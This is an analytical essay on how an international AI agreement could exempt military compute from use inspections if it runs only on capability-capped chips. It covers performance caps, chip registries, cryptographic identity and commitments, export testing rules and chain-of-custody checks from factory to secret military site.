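# Keeping uncapped chips out of an exempted defense compute pool

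## The exempted defense pool and what must be shown about it

Companies and governments train and run advanced AI systems on large numbers of specialized processors, known as AI chips. Because these chips are physical objects, are expensive and can be made by only a few firms, most proposals for an international agreement on AI start with the hardware. Governments would count the chips, keep them in known buildings and let inspectors check what they compute. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the least likely to let such inspectors in. One way around their refusal is to exempt military computing from checks on use, provided it runs only on chips of limited capability, or capped chips. The exempted defense pool is the computing that such a deal would free from inspection. No agreement of this kind exists. For one to work, a state would have to be able to show a rival that no uncapped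 chips had entered its pool.

### Why states leave defense out of AI rules

Two major texts on AI already exclude defense. The European Union's AI Act, in the version that the Council of the European Union issued for adoption in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The drafters explained in the preamble that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone and that public international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. They also cited the operational needs of security work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the act to simplify its implementation.

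The Council of Europe (2024), a separate and larger body, handled security and defense differently in its convention on AI and human rights. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defense without conditions. The European Commission (2025) traced this exclusion to the Statute of the Council of Europe, which keeps defense out of the organization's remit.

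These reasons mostly concern who has the authority to make rules. Neither exclusion places any conditions on military hardware in return. The EU's exclusion also depends on purpose, so a civilian product leaves the act's scope when an army adopts it for military purposes, and a military system comes under the act when a police force uses it. An exemption tied to hardware would instead apply to particular chips, which someone can count.

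Secrecy becomes the larger obstacle once an agreement involves inspection. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the access that lets an inspector confirm compliance may also expose the host's capabilities and weak points. They cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. For AI, even the locations of chips are sensitive, because an army that regards its chips as a crucial part of its strength will not want a rival to know where they all are.

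Shared facilities make this worse. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A monitor checking only whether one training run stayed below a limit could also learn how fast the state can mobilize its computing and which buildings do national security work.

### The bargain

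In writing on verification, the Prover is the state trying to demonstrate its compliance, and the Verifier is the state or body that checks. Each of two rivals in an agreement would normally play both parts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring AI data centers, assumes that the Prover is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies and that the Verifier is a similar alliance intent on stealing secrets. Both assumptions suit a defense exemption. A civilian data center's own account of its chips is weak evidence if companies collude with their government, and the Prover has good reason to withhold a map of its military sites if the Verifier is trying to steal secrets.

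Under the bargain, the Verifier gives up any view of what military computers do in exchange for assurance about their hardware. This is attractive because a test showing that a chip runs below a limit reveals much less than a log of the work done on it. Harack and colleagues note that a check that disclosed nothing beyond compliance might involve no trade-off.

Their ratings of what states can verify support the same conclusion. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only "limited" verifiability for rules on AI-enabled weapons even then. A negotiator who accepted those ratings might well ask about chips instead of weapons.

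States have reached agreement before by leaving out a disputed category. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections were also a chance to spy. Daley recounts that the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks. The defense bargain is more demanding because the Prover must meet a condition to get the exclusion and keep showing that it does.

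### What a cap measures

A capped chip is an AI chip built or permanently set so that it stays below agreed limits on, for example, speed, memory bandwidth or links to other chips. An uncapped chip exceeds at least one of them. For speed, the obvious candidate is total processing performance, or TPP, a score that US officials use in export rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write the formula as

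TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, the chip can perform each second. Each one is a multiplication followed by an addition, hence the factor of two. The count is "non-sparse", meaning it excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that doubles its rate by halving the bit length keeps the same score.

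Nvidia's H100, a data center chip that researchers commonly use as a unit of compute, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, which gives a score of 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. If an agreement set its cap at 5,000, a figure invented for illustration, the H100 would score about three times the cap and count as uncapped. A hypothetical chip that performs 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second would score 4,000 and pass, provided it also met the limits on memory and links.

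The measuring rule needs care because rounding changes the result. *Article II* of an earlier draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, rounds the H100's speed to 990 and gets 15,840. The 16-point difference doesn't matter for the H100, but it would matter a good deal to a manufacturer designing a chip to sit just under the limit.

A limit of this sort applies to each chip and doesn't restrict the combined computing capacity of many chips. In the invented example used from here on, a state declares 100,000 of the imaginary capped chips as its exempted defense pool. Together the chips score 400 million, or about 25,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity expressed as a number of H100s). Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents in any cluster outside monitored facilities, a limit that 64 of the capped chips in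 one building would exceed.

How much this matters depends on how well the chips can work together. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft treaty prohibits training. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days. The pool of 100,000 capped chips would need roughly 11 hours if its chips worked together as efficiently as H100s do. A cap on speed alone would therefore help the Verifier very little. Much of the protection has to come from the limits on links and memory, which must make a large group of capped chips poor at training a single model.

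Even those limits may weaken. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If they do, slow links will limit training less than they do now, and an agreement would probably need a ceiling on the number of capped chips as well. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that pace, in two years a chip that scores 4,000 could do what takes a score of 36,000 today, which is more than two H100s' worth. Negotiators can lower the limit later, but that won't change chips already installed at secret sites with permanent settings.

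A cap could also restrict what a chip is good for instead of how fast it runs. Some chips are better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider inference-only chips but doubt that existing designs would stay limited to inference, since engineers could probably adapt them for training with some effort. Designers would have to deliberately make future chips bad at training. Any cap that a skilled owner can undo raises the same concern, which is why the definition includes the word "permanently".

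### Two claims, one much harder than the other

The Prover's assurance consists of two claims, correctness and completeness. Correctness means that every declared item matches its description, so each of the 100,000 declared chips must be capped. Completeness means that the Prover declared everything it should have, so there must be no undeclared uncapped chips serving the military.

Suppose the state cheats with 1,000 uncapped H100s. It might install them among the declared chips and list them as capped, which would violate correctness. An inspector with access to the pool would have a list of known length and could test a sample of the chips on it, or all of them if both sides allowed enough time. This check is simple in principle, but secrecy makes access difficult.

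The state might also put the 1,000 chips in a building that appears on no list. The inspector could then test all 100,000 declared chips, find every one capped, and learn nothing about the hidden 1,000. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has something by producing it, but to show that something does not exist, it has to supply enough different kinds of evidence to make the alternatives implausible. This is difficult because a rival can always suggest another building where chips might be hidden.

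They describe three ways inspectors cope. Inspectors base their work on declared sites and objects, where firm conclusions are possible. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies in the declarations. And where the total supply of a key input is known, they can account for as much of it as possible, and the remainder limits how much hidden activity there could be. This last method suits AI chips fairly well, because every chip came out of a factory. If the Verifier knew how many uncapped chips the Prover had ever obtained, and could find nearly all of them in civilian data centers or confirm their destruction, the military could hold no more than the remainder.

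The method fails if the total is wrong. Harack and colleagues concede that secret production would make an account built on known chips misleading, though they add that money and skilled people committed to known production are not available for a secret plant. The Verifier can therefore only estimate the largest number of uncapped chips that could be missing, which will never be zero, and its government must decide whether to accept that number. Science does not settle that question, just as it did not settle in 1963 whether three or seven inspections a year were enough.

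### Three routes into the pool

An uncapped chip can reach the military by three routes. The Prover's own factories can make it after the agreement takes effect and either leave it out of their records or omit the cap listed in its paperwork. It can come from stocks made before the agreement, if the state leaves it out of the baseline declaration, the first full account of existing chips. Or it can be moved from a civilian data center, where the agreement allows uncapped chips under inspection.

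Factories are a risk for as long as they run, whereas old stocks in principle need to be dealt with only once. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every new chip enters a monitored site, the search for hidden chips is needed only when an agreement begins. But a chip missed in the first count will be missing from every later one. Old chips also remain a risk as world production grows. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some.

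Diversion from civilian holdings is the difficult case, because the chips are lawful until they move. If government and industry collude, no one has to steal the chips, because the owner can hand them over and report them as scrapped or in transit. The loss shows up only when someone compares the records with the chips in the racks. A chip registry, which tracks each chip's identity, type, holder and status, is meant to allow that comparison.

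A Verifier has to close all three routes at once, because even perfect monitoring of factories does not protect against 1,000 H100s that were already in a warehouse when the agreement took effect.

### How far published proposals go

Researchers have worked on most of these pieces separately. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chip production. Only three provide for inspections of chip factories, and two for detecting illegal trade in chips. Five would build limits on communication bandwidth or latency into the hardware, and two would build in limits on a chip's speed or numerical precision.

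The paper's tables contain no category for a military exemption. It uses "escape from control" to mean forbidden work at a monitored site, not the physical removal of chips to an unmonitored one. It also sets aside frictions over sovereignty and how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. These omitted questions make up most of the problem with a defense exemption.

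No published proposal appears to combine a military exemption with a hardware cap, though one may exist, since the field is young and its drafts are scattered. The closest texts mostly consider covering military uses rather than exempting them. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties might have to govern even very sensitive military uses, and they look for ways to check those uses without exposing secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* mentions exemptions only in passing, saying that some rules would need especially robust verification if military systems were not exempt. That is true of checks on use, but an exemption with a hardware condition would still need robust verification of the chips and the places they might have come from.

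## Design studies of a chip registry and a declared military inventory

A Verifier needs a list of all existing uncapped chips to find out whether any are missing. Researchers published five designs for such a list between 2023 and 2025. The designs were meant for monitored data centers, and none covers how a state should declare a military stock whose use nobody will inspect. Much of their content would still work for such a stock.

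### What the designs would record

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a "chip directory" that links each chip's unique identity to its owner. The directory is part of a larger scheme for policing big training runs, and mainly gives inspectors a list from which to draw random samples. A consortium of governments would track unfinished chips from one plant to the next, and whoever last held a missing item would be responsible for it. After the sale, the directory would need updating whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip.

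A Verifier would learn little about a defense pool from knowing who owns its chips, because a contractor may own chips that only an intelligence agency uses, and can move them from a commercial hall to a classified one without selling them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a system that also records location. States would report the identity, location and technical specifications of each chip, and of the machines that make chips, to an international organization. Data center chips could lawfully be only in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Inspectors could treat a chip found anywhere else as a violation without having to establish what its holder intended. Baker offered the sketch to show that inspectors could adapt methods from nuclear arms control, and did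 not recommend it as policy.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Data center operators would tell a central regulator which chips they own and where the chips are, and this record would be updated with each sale. They rate this as highly feasible and estimate it would take less than a year. They also warn that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Their estimate is more believable for keeping the records than for finding the existing chips.

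In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) designed a registry around a secure processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that can prove that the chip follows certain rules or enforce them. No version of this device that rivals would trust exists yet. The registry would list chips with and without the device, as well as data centers, chip factories and manufacturing equipment. Aarne and Petrie concluded that the device could make a registry unnecessary only if nobody could tamper with it, it always blocked violations, and chips without it caused no concern. An inventory would likewise be unnecessary if every chip in the world had an unbreakable cap, but civilian data centers will lawfully hold uncapped chips.

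Scher and colleagues give the most detailed timetable. Each state would submit its register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days, listing the location, type and quantity of its chips, how they connect to each other, and their serial numbers "where available". It would announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. The entry on connections would help a Verifier check a cap's limits on links. However, the register covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so a state could spread 1,000 uncapped H100s over 63 buildings and register none of them. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to escape the rule, but the register would not reveal a split, so a registry that protects a defense exemption has to include every uncapped chip.

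Two of the designs are similar to the defense bargain. Shavit wanted to free some chips from activity logging, for education and small research projects, and suggested limiting how those chips connect so that no one could use them for large training runs. Shavit left open how a Verifier would confirm the connections. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors, though they concede that unequal treatment might look unfair. They would still check what military chips compute. The defense bargain would not, so its registry has to be more reliable than theirs.

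### One chip from manufacture to destruction

The table below lists the entries a complete registry might hold for one of the 100,000 capped chips in the invented pool. Signatures are the least developed part of the published designs. The table assigns them so that nobody who could gain from a false entry signs it alone.

| Event | What the entry records | Who signs | What would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
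| Manufacture | Identity number, public key, model, factory, date | Factory and inspectors from both sides | More working chips leave the line than enter the registry, or a number appears twice |
| Certification of the cap | Measured speed, memory bandwidth and links | A test laboratory from each side | A later test gives a higher result |
| Sale | Seller, buyer, date, destination | Seller and buyer | The buyer does not confirm the sale |
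| Entry into the defense pool | New status, with a sealed note of the site | Military custodian and Verifier | The chip has no cap certificate, or a civilian site still lists it |
| Repair | Fault, parts replaced, dates out and back | Custodian and repair shop | The chip returns with another identity or a higher speed |
| Removal | Reason, date, next holder | Custodian and next holder | The chip never arrives |
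| Destruction | Identity, method, date | Destruction site and inspectors from both sides | The identity turns up again, or the remains do not match the count |

The sale needs both signatures because a seller acting alone could report a fake sale and keep the chips. The registry protects the cap most directly when chips enter the pool, because the Verifier can refuse to countersign for any chip without a certificate.

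Falsely reporting capped chips as broken or destroyed does little harm, because it can add only capped chips to the military's secret stock. It is much more dangerous with uncapped civilian chips. Suppose a country's civilian data centers hold 100,000 uncapped chips and 2 percent of them fail each year. If the operators report 3 percent, they gain 1,000 working chips a year that are officially broken. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by treating every broken or surplus chip as functional until inspectors certify its destruction, and by banning the sale of salvaged parts without permission.

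Baker would also have inspectors watch chips being destroyed, but suggests that old chips could instead be stored until they are obsolete. Storage is risky while algorithms keep improving, because a stored chip becomes more useful over time for reaching a given AI capability.

A registry that recorded chip movements only every 90 days would be too slow, since 1,000 H100s might need only 12 days for a prohibited training run. The 14-day notice for transfers covers movements by honest operators. Baker adds a minimum time that a site must keep chips after they arrive, because otherwise an operator could answer any request to see a chip by claiming to have just shipped it.

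### Serial numbers and secret keys

An inspector also has to know that the chip being inspected is the one in the record. Shavit's inspectors would ask for a particular chip and compare its serial number with the record. Manufacturers often burn this number into the hardware, where it can be read by eye and through software. A match would suggest that the Prover still has the chip. But serial numbers aren't secret, so anyone who has seen one can mark another chip with it, and an owner who controls the software may be able to make another chip report it. If the Prover copied 1,000 numbers from capped chips onto H100s and moved the capped chips to a warehouse, an inspector who checked only serial numbers would count 100,000 chips and find every number valid.

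A secret key is much harder to copy. Each chip holds a private key, a long random number that should never leave it, and the registry holds the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. The inspector sends a different number each time so that a cheat can't reuse an old signature.

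A factory that generates the private keys and loads them into the chips can keep copies, and if it is in the Prover's country, it may hand them over. Chips that generate their own keys avoid this problem, provided the Verifier can trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and that the device would lock if the two disagreed. They think customers could bear an increase in overhead from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent. An army would probably object more to having a rival's processor inside its computers with the power to lock them than to the added overhead.

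Keys can also be stolen. Shavit mentions side-channel attacks, which infer a key from physical traces such as a chip's power draw. Anyone who extracts the key can make another chip pass as the original. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s already contain private keys, but that existing chips would probably not withstand a capable state. Better-protected ones would take at least two more years. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's defenses, and relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage afterward. In an exempted pool, the owner has unlimited time with the chips, and inspectors see them rarely, if at all.

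An authentic key proves which chip is answering, but not that the chip is slow, so someone still has to measure its speed. A registry also can't easily catch copied identities when locations are secret. If the same identity appeared in two places on the same day, the fraud would be obvious, but only to someone allowed to compare the locations.

### Signatures that have to last

All these signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve quickly. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint December statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two AI companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so better programming won't remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the US government's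 post-quantum standards. Both companies intend to move their systems to new cryptography by the middle of 2027.

The statement names no algorithms, and the companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). Anyone drafting a registry today therefore cannot tell which older signature schemes are safe and would be wise not to rely on any one of them alone. Newer schemes can be weak too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, though no system in production was using it.

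A mathematical break of the keys inside chips would be worse than physical theft. A thief has to attack chips one at a time, but someone who could calculate private keys from public ones could use the registry's list to imitate every chip on it. To change the keys, technicians would need to reach every chip, including those at secret sites, and they couldn't do so if the designers had built the signature method permanently into the hardware. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years, so replacing old chips with new ones would eventually solve the problem.

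Inspectors in 2045 may still need to rely on a destruction certificate from 2028, and by then someone might be able to forge a signed certificate with any date. The simplest protection is for the Verifier to keep its own dated archive of everything it receives, so a forged certificate would have no matching copy there. The two sides could also sign every record under two unrelated signature schemes, and sign the archive again with a new scheme as soon as an old one looks doubtful.

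Disclosure also poses a diplomatic problem. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. If a registry shared by the United States and China had relied on the affected mathematics, the United States would have known about the flaw before China. Suspicions of this kind are old. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If each side chose one of the two signature schemes, neither would have to trust the other's choice.

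### What counts as a military holding

None of the five designs defines which chips are military. Ownership is a poor test, and so is purpose, because an inspector can't see it. A more workable rule, which follows from the bargain, is that every chip must be either capped or open to checks on its use.

The rule covers classified clouds, which are data centers that private contractors run for military and intelligence customers. If the contractor will not let inspectors check what the chips do, the chips must be capped, whoever owns them. An army could still rent time on uncapped chips in an ordinary commercial data center, but it would have to accept the checks that apply there. Buildings with both inspected and uninspected halls are a problem because someone could move a chip between them in minutes. Harack and colleagues' list of good practices includes keeping AI infrastructure away from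 sensitive sites where possible. An agreement could require separate buildings, or at least separate entrances that inspectors can watch.

Nuclear weapons laboratories are harder to cover. In the United States they belong to the Department of Energy, so a definition limited to the defense ministry would miss them. They also legitimately need very powerful computers to simulate warheads. Shavit notes that AI chips are also used for other scientific work, such as climate modeling, which there is no straightforward way to distinguish from training. A laboratory's promise to run only simulations would therefore be hard to verify. The laboratory would have to use capped chips or admit inspectors under the special procedures that Scher and colleagues propose for sensitive sites. Giving the laboratories a separate allowance of uncapped, uninspected chips would weaken the assurance that the bargain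 is meant to provide.

Intelligence agencies belong in the pool for the same reason armies do. Some agencies will not want to reveal how much computing they have, even as a share of a larger military total. The registry can accommodate them by marking a chip only as "exempted", without naming the agency that holds it.

A drone or missile may contain only one or two chips, but if uncapped chips were lawful in weapons, 1,000 missiles could serve as a store of 1,000 uncapped chips. Baker's list of lawful places leaves out weapons, which would keep data center chips out of them. Less powerful chips could go into weapons if they met the cap. A state at war could not produce destruction certificates for the chips it lost, but a false claim of loss would let it hide only capped chips.

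### The secrecy objection

A full inventory would show a rival how much computing power a military has, how fast the stock is growing and where to attack it. Scher and colleagues give this objection some support. They say that gathering chips in a few places has the advantage of making them easier for other states to watch and, if necessary, disable.

States have accepted similar risks before. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Scher and colleagues recount that the START I treaty of 1991 put coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. But a confidential declaration keeps the information only from the public, and the rival the general is worried about still receives it. Both countries also had missile submarines that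 could survive an attack on those bases. A military that depended on a few large data centers would have no such reserve.

The Prover could instead declare only its total number of chips. A total of 100,000 chips does not identify any target, and a Verifier can compare it with production and sales. It reveals some military strength, though factory monitoring would already have revealed much of that. But inspectors cannot test a total, because unless each chip has its own entry, the Prover could show them the same 10,000 chips at ten inspections.

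The registry could instead record approximate locations. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might prove roughly where they are, to prevent secret moves to another country. Such a record would not show an uncapped chip moving from a commercial data center to a base across town. It also offers limited secrecy, since an enemy that knows the region can search it for large buildings with heavy power use.

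Delayed disclosure does little to hide current locations, and it lets errors go unnoticed in the meantime. Chips may be replaced after a few years, but the buildings stay in use, so a list of old locations is still largely a list of current targets. If the Prover had wrongly listed 1,000 H100s as capped chips, a one-year delay would leave time for about 30 training runs on those chips at the level the draft treaty prohibits.

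### Committing to an inventory without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment is another way to keep locations secret. The Prover fixes its answer now and reveals it later, and the Verifier can detect any change. Shavit uses this method for training records. The developer first hands over a hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. Later it supplies the file inside a computer cluster that both sides trust, and they check that the file produces the same hash. No published design appears to apply the method to a chip inventory, but the steps would be much the same.

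Here is a version small enough to check by hand. Chip number 48,213 is at site 17. The Prover picks a secret random number, 862, and writes it after the site number to make 17,862. It squares this number, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder:

17,862² = 319,051,044 = 31,991 × 9,973 + 4,801.

The Prover gives the Verifier the chip's identity and the number 4,801. Months later, the Verifier draws chip 48,213 at random, and the Prover reveals 17 and 862. The Verifier repeats the calculation and gets the same number, 4,801. If the formula is sound, the Prover cannot have changed the site after learning which chip the Verifier had drawn.

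The random number keeps the site secret until then. Without it, a Verifier who knew there were 40 sites could run the formula for each one and see which fitted.

The Prover could cheat with this toy formula by claiming site 12 and the random number 057, because the square of 12,057 also leaves a remainder of 4,801. A real system would use a hash function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. If someone later discovered how, the Prover could rewrite any entry it had not yet opened. The two sides can limit that danger by periodically renewing the commitments with a newer function. The secrecy of the sites need not depend on matching inputs being hard to find. If the random number is much longer than the hash, and the function spreads its outputs evenly, every site will fit a given hash about equally well. Even a Verifier with unlimited computing power would then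 learn almost nothing about the site from the hash.

Opening entries can also reveal where the chips are. If the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 40 sites and the Verifier opens 100 entries at random, it will learn the locations of about 37 sites on average. The Prover can avoid this by leaving each chip's identity and cap certificate open to the Verifier and committing only to the chip's location. To test a chip without learning its site, the Verifier would ask the Prover to bring it out. Shavit suggests taking servers to a neutral inspection site after removing their data storage. The inspector would check the chip's key and speed there. The Verifier loses very little by not knowing a capped chip's location, since the agreement doesn't limit where in the pool it may be.

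The sealed locations would still be useful in a dispute. If satellite images showed a building that looked like a secret data center, the Prover could open the entries for that building to prove it had declared the chips months earlier. Inspectors could then count the racks. If the building held 1,000 undeclared H100s, the Prover would have no earlier entries to open for those chips.

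## Design studies of custody from factory to secret military site

A registry can track a chip only if someone checks it each time it changes hands. Each of the 100,000 capped chips in the hypothetical pool starts in a factory that inspectors can watch and ends in a building they may never see. The Verifier therefore needs a chain of custody, an unbroken, checkable record of who held each chip and where, from factory to final site. Researchers have designed most links in this chain for civilian data centers or for chips with sealed security processors, and the military end is the least developed.

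### From wafer to tested chip

Factories make many chips on a silicon wafer, and other plants cut up the wafer and mount each chip in a package, often with its memory. Shavit warned in 2023 that these later plants were less concentrated than the factories, so wafers and loose chips would need secure transport between them. This is less of a problem for the most powerful chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC of Taiwan dominates the advanced packaging those chips need, and that no alternative matches its scale or yield. A capped chip might need only simpler packaging, which more plants can do. If so, chips bound for the defense pool would be harder to track at this stage than uncapped ones.

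The packaging plant's record is mainly a count of chips going in and packages coming out, with an identity number for each package. For the physical check, Aarne and Petrie would put cameras in every plant that makes or handles their proposed security processors and keep one person from each major bloc on site. They would also screen the staff for links to intelligence agencies and ship parts between plants in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it. Most physical attacks on a chip or its seal leave damage that an inspector can find later.

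The chip then goes for testing, where it gets its cap certificate. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a chip designer who colludes with the state and publishes false specifications. An inspector could roughly check the specifications by comparing the chip with a known one. For a precise answer, a laboratory would strip the chip layer by layer, scan each layer under a microscope, work out how much the circuits can do in each clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately.

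The precise method is worth the trouble because a speed test measures only how fast a chip runs during the test. Its maker might have left some circuits idle to switch on later. Baker and colleagues point out that chip designers normally have the authority to sign updates to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. A cap that depended on firmware would last only until the maker signed a new version. A permanent cap has to be built into the circuits, and verifying it requires examining them.

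Researchers disagree about how much inspecting chips can achieve. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, and nobody can prove that two chips are identical, so dozens of clean samples would not guarantee that the rest were clean. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that chip companies already take products apart to investigate failures and patent disputes, and suggest that laboratories could save time by scanning different layers of several copies at once. But they still list matching a scanned layout to the claimed design as an open research problem.

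The objection is strongest where a single altered chip could do the damage, for instance by giving an outsider access to a protected cluster. A state would need hundreds or thousands of disguised uncapped chips for the stock to be useful, and Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection may seriously constrain cheating that involves many chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests the two sides might also have to evaluate each other's chip designs. Harack and colleagues expect leading manufacturers to resist anything that exposes their trade secrets. A capped chip is well behind the best products and probably contains fewer secrets worth protecting, so its design may be easier to show to a rival.

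### The US test for exported chips

The United States already requires independent tests before certain commercial chips can leave the country. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, changed how the bureau reviews license applications to sell AI chips to China and Macau. The bureau previously presumed that it would deny these licenses. It now decides case by case for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include Nvidia's H200. These limits are much looser than the hypothetical cap of 5,000, but an agreement could use the same procedure with lower limits.

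The exporter declares the chip's speed, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, packaged memory capacity and peak power use, and explains any changes to the model's specifications since its launch. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an outside laboratory confirms that every figure except peak power use is no higher than declared. The laboratory may test a representative sample of its choosing, and the rule sets no minimum sample size. It must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, have no stake in any party to the sale, and earn nothing from the export except its fee. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose access to the case-by-case review until they name another.

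A defense agreement could copy much of this, especially the laboratory's right to choose the sample and the requirement that the certificate come before the shipment. The laboratory's independence would be harder to copy. In an export sale, the government that sets the limit would be harmed if the chips exceeded it, so it has reason to want an honest test, but a state equipping its own army would benefit from chips that were faster than declared. China would therefore put little trust in a US laboratory's certificate for chips going to the Pentagon, however scrupulous the laboratory was. The export rule excludes laboratories under Chinese control, whereas a defense agreement would need a laboratory from each side.

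The military buyer can't be relied on to report uncapped chips. Customers complain when a chip is slower than advertised, but an army wouldn't complain about getting a faster one.

Border officials can stop a shipment of exported chips that lacks a certificate. Chips that a country makes for its own military cross no border, so the agreement would have to create a similar barrier, such as a warehouse that releases chips only with both sides' signatures. The certificate would also have to list every chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks only for confirmation of a shipment's specifications, which would not help an inspector tell years later whether the laboratory had passed a particular chip. The Bureau's rule was not meant for military customers, and exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, who may not use them remotely either.

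The rule's definition of link bandwidth leaves out connections between chips in the same package. If a defense cap used this definition, two capped chips could share a package, exchange data at any speed and work much like one larger chip. Negotiators could prevent this by applying the limits to whole packages.

### Leaving the destination to chance

If the state prepared a special batch of 1,000 chips that pass the speed test but can exceed the cap later, it would still have to get them to the army. Aarne and Petrie would make this difficult by sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing sites and giving each customer as random a mix of devices as possible. They proposed this for security processors, but it works equally well for capped chips.

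If the factory makes a million chips of the capped model in a year and the military takes 100,000 at random, the military will get about 100 of the 1,000 prepared chips. The chance that it gets even 150 is less than one in 100,000. The other 900 or so go to civilian buyers, where inspectors can test them for years.

To get 1,000 into the pool, the state would have to prepare about 10,000, which makes discovery before shipment far more likely. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000 in depth. If testers pick each chip with probability *p*, the chance that they pick at least one of *n* prepared chips is

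1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.001, the chance that testers select at least one prepared chip is 63 percent if there are 1,000 such chips and 99.995 percent if there are 10,000. The testers would still have to recognize the chip as prepared, and whether scanning would let them do so is disputed.

Random assignment works only if the army uses the same chip model as civilian buyers, because a chip made only for the military can't be assigned to anyone else. It also requires that neither side control the draw, so each should supply part of the random number that decides it. Civilian buyers who collude with the state could later pass any prepared chips they receive to the army, unless the registry ties each chip to its assigned buyer and inspectors check that the buyer still has it. If every chip of the model has the same hidden feature, the draw makes no difference, and only a review of the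 design would help.

### Assembly, transport and acceptance

After testing, an assembler mounts the chips on boards, installs these in servers and connects the servers. The registry should now link each chip to its server. The physical check has to cover everything on the board, because an assembler could add an uncapped chip beside the certified ones. Harack and colleagues think inspectors have ample means to confirm that a data center contains exactly the specified hardware, connected as specified. Such checks are easier in an assembly plant, before coolers cover the chips, than at a working military site.

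The sender and receiver both need to sign a list of the chip identities in each shipment. Baker would add video surveillance in transit and have inspectors examine random samples for tampering soon after production and again in storage. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that the risk of losing chips in transport grows as the number needed for a violation falls. This risk applies mainly to uncapped civilian chips. For capped chips on the way to the defense pool, the greater danger is that someone replaces them. Counting boxes on arrival would not reveal a substitution, so the receiver also has to check seals and chip keys.

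The military then accepts the servers, and this may be the Verifier's last chance to see them. Each side has reason to distrust a test that the other runs alone, since foreign inspectors could plant something in the servers and the military could alter them. Taking turns doesn't solve this, because whoever goes last gets the final chance to interfere. Harack and colleagues say that a random order of tests might overcome this problem if the checks were quick and cheap.

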